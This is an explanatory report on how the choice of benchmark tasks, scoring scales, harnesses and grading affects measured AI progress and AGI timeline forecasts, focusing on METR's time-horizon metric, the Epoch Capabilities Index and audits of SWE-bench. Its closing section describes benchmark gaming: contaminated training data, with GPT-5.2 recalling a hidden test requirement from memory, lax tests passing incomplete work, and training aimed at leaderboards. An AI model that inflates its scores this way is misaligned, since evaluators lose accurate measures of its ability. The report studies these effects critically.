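# How benchmark selection affects measured AI progress and forecasts of AGI timelines

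## What benchmarks measure and how forecasters use them

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model. Forecasters plot these scores against time and extend the trend to estimate when AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to outperform people at most tasks. Both the trend and the estimated date depend on which tasks the benchmark's designers chose, how they score them and how hard developers optimise for them.

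Benchmarks have steered AI research for decades. In 1987, the first speech benchmark from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency showed that the best AI of the day could not beat plain statistical methods. This result helped bring on an "AI winter", a long decline in interest and funding. In 2012, a neural network beat its rivals at classifying pictures in the ImageNet benchmark and set off the boom in deep learning. John Pavlus recounts both episodes in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) and calls benchmarks the rulers of AI, meaning that they both measure and govern it.

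### How runs become a score

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, divides a benchmark into test data and a metric. The test data pair each input with a desired output, and the metric turns successes and failures into a number. Many recent benchmarks test agents, systems that work through a task in many steps by running code and reading the results. In these benchmarks, the desired output is often a condition the agent's work must meet rather than a stored answer. For example, a repaired program must pass its tests, or a new version must run thirty times faster than the old one.

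In one run, an evaluator gives the model a task, lets it work until it submits an answer or reaches a limit, and passes the result to the grader, usually another program. The same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so evaluators often repeat each task several times. The usual headline score is the average success rate over all tasks and runs.

During a run, the model works within a harness (or scaffold), the software that supplies its tools, memory and prompts and sets its limits. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested most of their models in a basic harness with Python, a command line and very simple management of the model's limited memory. OpenAI's o1 struggled with tools, so they gave it a different harness, in which the model drafts a plan, proposes six possible commands and rates them before the software executes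 the best-rated one. In their experience, this kind of work on a harness can change a model's performance a great deal, so a score reflects both the model and its harness.

Even a careful test gives only indirect evidence of an ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users take it to measure, and Eriksson and colleagues list problems with it among the systemic flaws of current benchmarking. For example, if a set of 500 bug repairs is used to represent "software engineering", a model could score 90% because it is a good engineer or because short, isolated repairs are the easy part of an engineer's job, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

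Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that one more point on a benchmark may represent a trivial gain in ability or a large one, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. This matters more for forecasting than for ranking models because, without units of equal size, whether AI is "improving exponentially" depends as much on the benchmark's scale as on AI.

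### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems and employs most of Kwa's team, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled human. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. The measure has become central to forecasting. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

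Task length is appealing partly because it can compare models of widely different ability. Ordinary benchmarks saturate, meaning that scores come so near the maximum that the test no longer separates models, and no single one spans both GPT-2 of 2019 and the models of 2025. Task length also reflects an apparent weakness of AI agents. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents seem to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills for any single step.

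Kwa and colleagues began with about 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. One of the longer tasks takes eight hours and involves writing custom graphics-processor code to speed up a program for testing trading strategies.

The team then timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks and paid them bonuses for success and speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less sensitive to a single very slow attempt than the ordinary mean is. For 21 tasks, the team had to rely on researchers' estimates instead. The data consist of more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work.

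Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and every run counted as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, such as a program's speed, the team set the pass mark at human performance.

The last step is a curve. Success is close to certain on tasks of a few seconds and falls as tasks get longer, and against the logarithm of human time the fall looks like a stretched, reversed S. The team fitted a logistic curve to each model's results separately:

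S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here S(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, while h and b are two numbers that the analysts fit to the model's results. When t equals h the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The number b is the steepness: the larger it is, the faster success drops as tasks grow past h. Setting S(t) equal to any probability p and solving for t gives the p-horizon:

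t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/b)

In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) uses this formula to calculate the 80% horizon, for which the bracket equals 1/4. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, its 80% horizon is one hour when b is 2 and 24 minutes when b is 0.86. The 24-minute result, a fifth of the 50% horizon, is closer to the results for real models. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

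The formula gives a horizon for any p, whether or not data support it. For 99% success, the model with b at 0.86 would have a horizon of about 35 seconds. In a January post on the metric's limits, METR (2026) estimates that actually measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. Even the 80% horizon depends partly on how the curve is fitted. Because two numbers describe the entire curve, a model that improves on its hardest tasks can get a lower 80% horizon.

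The estimates are also uncertain at 50%. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Some of the uncertainty comes from the times humans take to complete the tasks. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time of the best horizon changed by less than 10% in every variation.

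Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take, and instead estimated the relation from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains on the chart. Human time gives the scale a familiar unit but does not fully remove the problem Lewis describes.

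### What a horizon does not measure

The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how hard a task is for a person, not how long an AI can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer steps.

A model with a two-hour time horizon fails half the time on two-hour tasks, so a manager can't hand over all of them. METR notes that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use, which demands good perception of the screen, than on software tasks.

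The person in the comparison is a capable newcomer rather than an experienced employee. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix issues in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At those ratios, a task rated at two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes.

### Capability and reliability

An average success rate also doesn't show how a model's failures are spread across tasks. For example, agents A and B could both average 80% over many runs of a 100-task test if A solved the same 80 tasks every time and always failed the other 20, while B solved each task in 80% of runs.

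If each agent attempts every task five times, Agent A succeeds on all five attempts at 80 of the tasks, while Agent B does so at only about 33, since 0.8^5 is about 0.33. If one success in five is enough, A still manages 80 tasks and B manages practically all 100. A lacks the capability to do the other 20 tasks, while B lacks reliability, which is how consistently and predictably a system succeeds, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. An employer who knew A's record could give the 20 tasks it always fails to people and trust A with the rest, but someone would have to check all of B's work.

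METR fits its curve using only each task's length and the model's success rate on it, so A and B get the same horizon if their average success rates match at every length. Real models mix both patterns. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR looked at its runs on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its reliability gap at this length is the difference between the roughly two thirds of tasks it could do at least sometimes and the roughly one third it could do every time.

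### From a score to a date

In AI forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated milestone. Writers use "AGI" for several different milestones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines it as a level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. The researcher Richard Ngo proposed a "one-month AGI", which would beat most knowledgeable people at a task even if they had a month of working hours to do it. The AI Futures Project forecasts an "automated coder", an AI that takes over the coding work of an AI laboratory. An automated coder might arrive years before an AI that outperforms people at most tasks, so two forecasters can give different dates for AGI without disagreeing.

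After fixing the milestone, a forecaster takes scores on a selection of tasks, fits a trend to them, and chooses a threshold to represent the milestone. The forecast date is when the trend crosses that threshold. Kwa and colleagues chose a 50% horizon of one working month (167 hours) as their threshold, and specified that this meant a month of software work, not one-month AGI.

Their arithmetic shows which errors matter most. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every 218 days. From 39 minutes to 167 hours is about eight doublings, which puts the crossing 4.8 years after o1's release. If the true horizon of o1 were only half as long, the date would slip by one doubling, or 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would slip by another 4.8 years. (Horizons in fact rose about sixfold in the nine months after METR published the paper,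 much faster than this example assumes.)

Choices at every other step also affect the result. When METR (2026) revised its test suite in January, it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and switched to new testing software, and each model's estimated horizon changed somewhat. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four trends with different shapes to the same data equally well, but their forecasts diverge. According to METR, the AI Futures Project's model can predict the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, depending on a single parameter for how sharply horizon growth accelerates.

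Whether the chain as a whole overstates progress is disputed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that it does, and by a growing margin, because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. The best evidence for his view comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks of two to four hours. In March, METR had already put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The comparison is rough, since the models, the tasks and the ways of judging success all differ, but a gap that large suggests that the benchmark overstates ability. It is weaker evidence that the benchmark overstates the rate of improvement, because OpenAI's figure for the same tasks had doubled from 23% in March.

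METR has itself moved towards less clear-cut work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

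The other dispute is over which way persistent unreliability should move a forecast. If a milestone needs 80% success and 80% horizons are a fifth as long as 50% horizons, AI will reach it about 2.3 doublings later than if 50% success were enough. That is a delay of about 16 months at the rate Kwa and colleagues measured for 2019 to 2025, one doubling every 207 days. The delay stays fixed only if horizons at high reliability grow as fast as 50% horizons. METR expects them to, because the trends at 50% and 80% are similar, but it has no measurements at 99%. If they grow more slowly, the delay lengthens with every doubling. But where its work is easy to check, an agent like B can try again after a failure, so a 50% horizon may be all that the milestone requires. Reliability might also be rising in ways that average scores do not show, in which case a forecast that assumes no improvement would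 put the date too late.

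## How the choice of tasks changes the measured rate of progress

The same gain in ability can add 76 percentage points to the score on one set of tasks and 33 on another.

### One improvement on four benchmarks

Exam designers describe tests with item-response theory, a family of statistical models in which every test-taker has an ability and every question or task (an item) has a difficulty. In the simplest version, the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two:

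P = 1/(1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher.

Suppose the ability of the best AI system rises from −2 to +2 over four years, one unit a year. On a benchmark whose items all have difficulty 0, its score rises from 12% to 88%. On a benchmark whose items are spread evenly from −6 to +6, its score is the average of the formula over that range, which rises only from about 33% to 67%. Many of these items are far too easy or far too hard for the system throughout the four years, so its results on them hardly change. The table adds a benchmark of hard items, all at +4, and one of easy items, all at −4.

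| Year | Ability | All items at 0 | Items from −6 to +6 | All items at +4 | All items at −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | 33% | 0.2% | 88% |
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 42% | 0.7% | 95% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.8% | 98% |
| 3 | +1 | 73% | 58% | 4.7% | 99.3% |
| 4 | +2 | 88% | 67% | 12% | 99.8% |

An analyst who saw only the first benchmark would conclude that progress sped up in the second year and slowed down in the fourth. On the evenly spread items, progress would look steady, at about eight points a year. On the hard benchmark, it would look exponential, because the score multiplies by 2.5 to 2.7 every year. On the easy benchmark, AI would seem to have stopped improving.

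### Scores without a natural unit

Plotting ability instead of the score would remove these distortions, but ability has no natural unit either. If A stands for e^ability and D for e^difficulty, the formula becomes A/(A + D), which gives the same prediction for every system on every item. But the system in the example, which improved by one unit a year on the original scale, now improves by a factor of 2.7 a year. Both scales fit any test result equally well, so whether ability grows linearly or exponentially depends on the choice of scale.

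Lewis raises the same objection to Elo ratings, which rank players or AI models by who beats whom. If a model's chance of outscoring a rival on a maths test goes from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, its rating rises by the same amount each time, but its mathematical ability may not have risen by equal amounts.

Human time has a natural unit, but it gives METR's time horizon an even scale only if each doubling of that time makes tasks harder for AI by a consistent amount. Fithian and Drew Nguyen, both statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalyzed METR's data to test this.

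The first model replaces METR's straight line between log human time and difficulty with a curve that can bend but never fall, and that is the same for all the AIs. A second, fuller model also lets a task's difficulty deviate from the curve, partly by an amount it shares with related tasks and partly by an amount of its own. This model also allows an AI's repeated runs on a task to have similar outcomes. If runs were independent, an AI would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of the tasks it attempted, but in the data this happens on 83%.

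Nguyen and Fithian compared the models by fitting them to four fifths of the task families and predicting the results on the rest, repeating this with different families held out until they had predicted every one. Both of their models beat a version of METR's on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual AIs the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

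The fitted curve is nearly straight except for a flat stretch from about 2 to 30 minutes, which a model can cross with only a small gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar success rates at every task length, although their horizons are almost two doublings apart.

METR's published chart happens to avoid most of this distortion. METR fits a straight line, so its horizons match the abilities in Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). They match that model's own horizons less closely. METR's chart is therefore a good plot of ability on a logistic scale, but its labels in minutes are unreliable for models in the flat band, such as GPT-4 at about 4 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

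Their result matters more for predicting where the trend goes next. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising with human time at the same rate beyond that. If the curve flattens again before Kwa and colleagues' one-month threshold, AI could cross that stretch quickly with little new ability. If it steepens, AI would need larger gains in ability to make the same measured progress.

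### Who chooses the tasks

Most readers see benchmark scores in the announcements of new models, where developers choose which to feature. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 146 (63.2%) were mentioned by only one developer and 89 (38.5%) for only one model. The most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16.0%.

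Developers also disagree about what a benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but developers presented it as a coding test in only 53.7% of announcements. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

This fragmentation leaves forecasters few long series of comparable scores. It also lets developers leave out tests on which a new model did badly, which would make progress look faster than it was. The size of this effect is unknown because Baack and colleagues could count only the scores developers featured, not those they withheld. With only one year of data, Baack and colleagues also could not check whether developers drop a benchmark when their models stop improving on it.

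Benchmark developers make an earlier selection when they choose which tasks to include. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original study, writes that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. These tasks are slightly above current ability, where scores are about to climb fastest. When scores approach 100%, developers retire the benchmark and build a harder one. A series of such benchmarks will show one steep climb after another, even if ability rises slowly, because it leaves out tasks that nobody expects AI to manage soon. The same practice makes AI look weak when a benchmark is released, because developers have left out much of what it can already do.

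Designers also prefer tasks that a program can grade cheaply. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of METR's measure, argues that this biases all benchmarks in AI's favour. To write an automatic check, a designer must already know what a solution looks like, and the essay suggests that such problems tend to be easier than those where nobody knows what a solution looks like. Developers can also train a model on the same kind of check. Kwa accepts the second point, reasoning that anything a program can grade can become training material, so to avoid overestimating real-world performance, a designer would have to build more realistic training settings than the AI companies have.

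A benchmark task must also be self-contained, so that evaluators can run it many times under the same conditions. None of METR's tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person, but most projects that take people months require collaboration. Kwa concludes that a horizon of three years has no clear meaning. It could mean that an AI can complete a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or that it can do the whole project alone, and no task in the suite distinguishes the two.

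### Horizons in other domains

Kwa and his colleague Vincent Cheng tested whether METR's trend also held on other tasks. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), they estimated horizons from nine benchmarks with public scores. They fitted a logistic curve where they had results for separate tasks or difficulty levels. Many leaderboards gave only an overall percentage. For those, they assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on METR's tasks, and calculated the horizon that would produce that percentage.

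On science questions, mathematics contests and programming, models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every 2 to 6 months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were much shorter and about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain part of the gap, since OSWorld, which introduced a benchmark of such tasks, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to them.

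Measured rates of progress differ widely between tasks. Time horizons doubled about every 3 months on a mock version of the AIME contest, but about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. In a year, a horizon would grow about 16-fold at the first rate and 1.5-fold at the second. AIME 2025 was also the most popular benchmark in the developer announcements that Baack and colleagues studied. Self-driving was the slowest series and the only one that did not come from a benchmark. We would expect this if benchmarks were selected for tasks on which AI improves quickly, but one physical domain is weak evidence of such selection.

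The paper acknowledges that benchmark designers may pick domains where they expect progress soon after publication, which would bias the comparison towards fast growth. The paper's shortcut for overall percentages can also distort a trend. On LiveCodeBench, where the shortcut could be checked against the full method, it made horizons appear to grow faster than they did.

For some tasks, the time a human needs is a poor measure of how hard the task is for a model. The length of a video barely affects whether a model answers questions about it correctly, and on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if doubling the length of a task multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half the models.

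The satirical post *METR Time Horizon 2.0* shows why such a rule is necessary. It applies METR's method to Microsoft Excel on 23 chosen tasks and finds an 80% horizon of 6.5 hours, more than double that of Claude Mythos Preview, and a 50% horizon of 54 working weeks. At 40 hours a week, these two results imply that the odds of failure rise by a factor of only about 1.18 with each doubling of task length, so METR's rule would exclude Excel. The rule can't detect a subtler selection of tasks on which human time does predict difficulty but which still suit the software unusually well.

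The choice of tasks also matters for ordinary office work. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* notes that people completed about 73% of OSWorld's tasks, in a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%. AI systems could already find information in long texts that most people would need days to read. The same generation of models therefore had a time horizon of less than two minutes or of several days, depending on the task.

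### Many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks to reduce the influence of any single one. It applies item-response theory to whole benchmarks. Each model gets one ability value, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch chooses the values that together best reproduce all the known scores.

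The fit uses models tested on several benchmarks to place those benchmarks on a common scale. If models that score 50% on benchmark X score only 10% on benchmark Y, the fit assigns Y a higher difficulty. When later models reach 99% on X, their scores on Y can still distinguish them, so the scale continues after X saturates. The scale also corrects for the uneven curves in the worked example, because a jump from 27% to 50% on one benchmark and a jump from 42% to 50% on another can count as the same gain.

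According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, so GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 is 24 points on the ECI or a factor of 61 in time horizon. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, with a doubling every 89 days since 2024 compared with every 196 days over the whole series.

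The agreement between the two measures strengthens the case that progress accelerated around 2024, but both depend on tasks that are easy to grade and that developers work hard to improve on. The ECI also has no external unit. Lewis compares it to IQ because the statistical model determines the size of its intervals. Nguyen and Fithian note that doing without an external measure such as human time lets Epoch include many more benchmarks but makes its scores harder to interpret.

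### A half-year on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must work out by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designed it, looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and people can solve all of the puzzles. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. At its usual pace, the ECI would rise about 7 points in those six months.

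Progress on ARC-AGI-3 also seems to accelerate sharply, from about 7 points a month between March and July to about 24 a month between July and September. If all its puzzles were equally hard, however, the item-response formula would convert these scores to a gain of about one unit of ability a month in both periods. The acceleration could come entirely from the shape of the curve. (The puzzles surely vary in difficulty, so the conversion is only a rough check.)

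On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness raised the score as much as moving to a newer model did. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on its Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's limited memory. Both results date from the same day. An analyst who plotted the 99.9% after Opus 5's 30.2% would record a gain of 70 points in six weeks, more than twice the like-for-like gain of 33. The higher score shows what Astra can do with software made for it, but it doesn't belong in a series whose earlier scores came from a common harness.

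### The dispute over METR's tasks

METR's task suite has attracted the most detailed criticism because many forecasts rely on it. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, that the tasks are too artificial and the human completion times too unreliable to support any conclusion about the speed of progress.

Witkin draws on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A program grades every task, few penalize a single mistake, none involves other agents, and little changes in the environment unless the agent changes it. METR also rated its tasks for "messiness", and in its original study no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. It is a good reason to lower estimates of what models could do in early 2025. It is weaker evidence about the rate of improvement, because the trends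 on messier and tidier tasks were similar, as a commenter on *The “Length” of “Horizons”* points out.

Witkin's criticism of the human completion times bears more directly on the slope. METR found its participants mainly through its employees' professional networks, and he estimates that it had only about three successful attempts per task in the main set. It paid participants by the hour plus bonuses, but only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus, so most could earn more by working slowly.

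If all the human completion times were inflated by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. Witkin argues that the error grows with task length, because very short tasks leave little time to save, but an expert might finish a long one far sooner than the experienced outsiders METR hired. If so, correcting the times would reduce the long ones by a larger factor than the short ones, which would lengthen the doubling time. METR's confidence intervals account for which tasks happen to be in the suite, but not for this error, because METR fixed the human times before calculating the intervals.

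METR did not comment before the article appeared, but Kwa published a general reply to critics that January, without naming Witkin. He agrees that top engineers would be faster than METR's participants. But other choices worked in the opposite direction. METR ignored failed attempts, and if it had counted a failure after several hours as evidence that the task takes longer than that, the measured lengths would have been greater. Kwa expects that even an error that grows with task length would not change the doubling time much, because METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000.

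A rough calculation supports him on the long-run trend. If the times are right for the shortest tasks and ten times too long for the longest, with the error growing smoothly in between, the true range is a factor of 1,000 instead of 10,000. A doubling time of 7 months then becomes a little over 9, which is noticeably slower but still rapid growth.

Measurements of recent growth are more vulnerable to errors in task length. Suppose only tasks longer than half an hour have overestimated times, and the overestimate reaches a factor of five at eight hours. A task rated at eight hours would then really take 96 minutes. The increase from 30 minutes to 8 hours would be fewer than two doublings instead of four, and progress over that range would be less than half as fast as it looks. Kwa acknowledges that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025 because most of the longer tasks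 have only estimated times, a weakness his colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out to him.

The longer tasks were also few. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counted 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original suite, the range in which the best models advanced during 2025. Solving one more of them would raise a model's success rate in that range by 7 percentage points. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* criticizes the substantial overlap between the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given that the models came out 15 months apart and the second was plainly better.

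Saturation has also made the newest estimates more sensitive to statistical choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. The correction made the recent trend slightly less steep, though the tasks and the models' results had not changed.

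When readers pointed Witkin to similar trends in other domains, he replied in the comments at Transformer that those benchmarks have the same faults: many of the times given for humans to complete the tasks are guesses, the tasks are just as unrealistic, and AI companies train hard for all of them. He argues that anyone who already knows AI is improving at software engineering should learn nothing more from METR's graph. He is right that the domains don't independently confirm the trend, as Kwa and Cheng's caveats suggest. But over the six-year trend, the errors he identifies are too small to hide the difference between a doubling time of seven months and one of several years, so the graph is still informative.

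METR's expansion of the suite in January 2026 gives a partial test of whether the choice of tasks changes the measured rate of progress. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from about 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, partly because METR also changed its testing software. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. However, METR reused its earlier estimates for the oldest models instead of retesting them, and many of the tasks and human times were the same. The result suggests that the long-run slope doesn't depend on exactly which of METR's tasks are in the suite, but it can't rule out an error that the old and new tasks share.

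## How optimising for headline benchmarks can inflate scores

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI leaderboards. A score depends partly on ability and partly on factors such as luck, practice with the test's format and loopholes in the grader. A developer that keeps whichever version of a model scores highest selects for those factors as well as ability.

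Suppose a developer trains many versions of one model. Their scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points because of differences in ability and 4 points because of everything else. If the two sources of variation are independent and follow bell curves, the average share of a version's lead that reflects ability is

3²/(3² + 4²) = 36%

If a version scores 10 points above the average, therefore, only about 3.6 of those points come from ability. Models released years apart differ much more in ability. If the standard deviation is 20 points for ability and still 4 for the rest, ability accounts for 96% of the points above the average. Selecting on scores can make a leaderboard nearly useless for choosing between similar models but hardly distort a trend over several years, as long as the part of the score unrelated to ability does not grow. Developers can make it grow in several ways, some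 unintentional.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test problems or their answers. It is hard to avoid on SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard coding benchmark, because its 500 tasks come from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects whose code and fixes are public. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see.

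OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for contamination in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, official fix and tests, and had it question the three models over 15 turns to find out what they had memorised. Another model judged how much task-specific detail each answer contained. For the worst cases, OpenAI also checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer in its questions. All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

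GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. This is better evidence that memory raised the score than the fact that a model remembers a fix, which does not prove it. In one task, the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which is not explicitly requested in the bug report. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from a later release of the software.

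If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 tasks from memory, contamination added about 6 percentage points to its score. The real effect could be smaller, since a good programmer might guess some of the unstated requirements, or larger, since memory may also have helped with ordinary tasks. OpenAI gives no overall estimate, but it has stopped reporting the benchmark.

### Faulty tasks

OpenAI also checked the benchmark for faults, which is how it found the almost impossible tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details such as a specific function name, so they rejected working fixes. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. One such task came from a code change that fixed three bugs,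 but its description covered only one of them.

Faults like these make models look worse than they are. About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty, so a perfect programmer who could not guess the hidden requirements would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. Models were approaching the highest score that the tests fairly allowed, but a forecaster could have read the slow rise as AI progress in coding levelling off.

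OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

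Many of the tests in SWE-bench Pro are too strict, like those in its predecessor, but others are too lax and pass incomplete work. For 9.4% of the tasks, lax tests were the problem that engineers named most often. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks would score at most 70%, so the 80.3% score must include passes on at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests, good guesses about unstated requirements and contamination could all have contributed to those passes. OpenAI published no corrected scores, so the net effect of the faults on SWE-bench Pro scores is unknown.

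Errors in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult unpublished mathematics problems, lowered models' scores. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original set. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked in a similar order afterwards but that their scores were "higher across the board". An incorrect answer key usually lowers a model's score because a correct answer won't match it.

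Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 hardest problems, called Tier 4, and removed another 7. If all 19 had caused the grader to reject correct answers, a mathematician who solved every problem would have scored 62%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected set. An analyst who compared this score directly with earlier scores on the uncorrected problems would count the effect of the corrections as AI progress.

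### Training for the test

A developer can also raise a score by training on problems that resemble the test's but don't appear in it. The higher score may reflect real improvement, since practising mathematics problems can make a model better at mathematics. How misleading it is depends on how much of the gain carries over to other tasks.

Singh and colleagues measured one case of score inflation on Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to Elo. Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, a developer whose models compete there.

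"The Leaderboard Illusion" compares versions of a model trained with the same budget but different proportions of data from Chatbot Arena. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts for which another AI model judges the answers, the win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix. The same training had only limited benefits on the other tasks tested.

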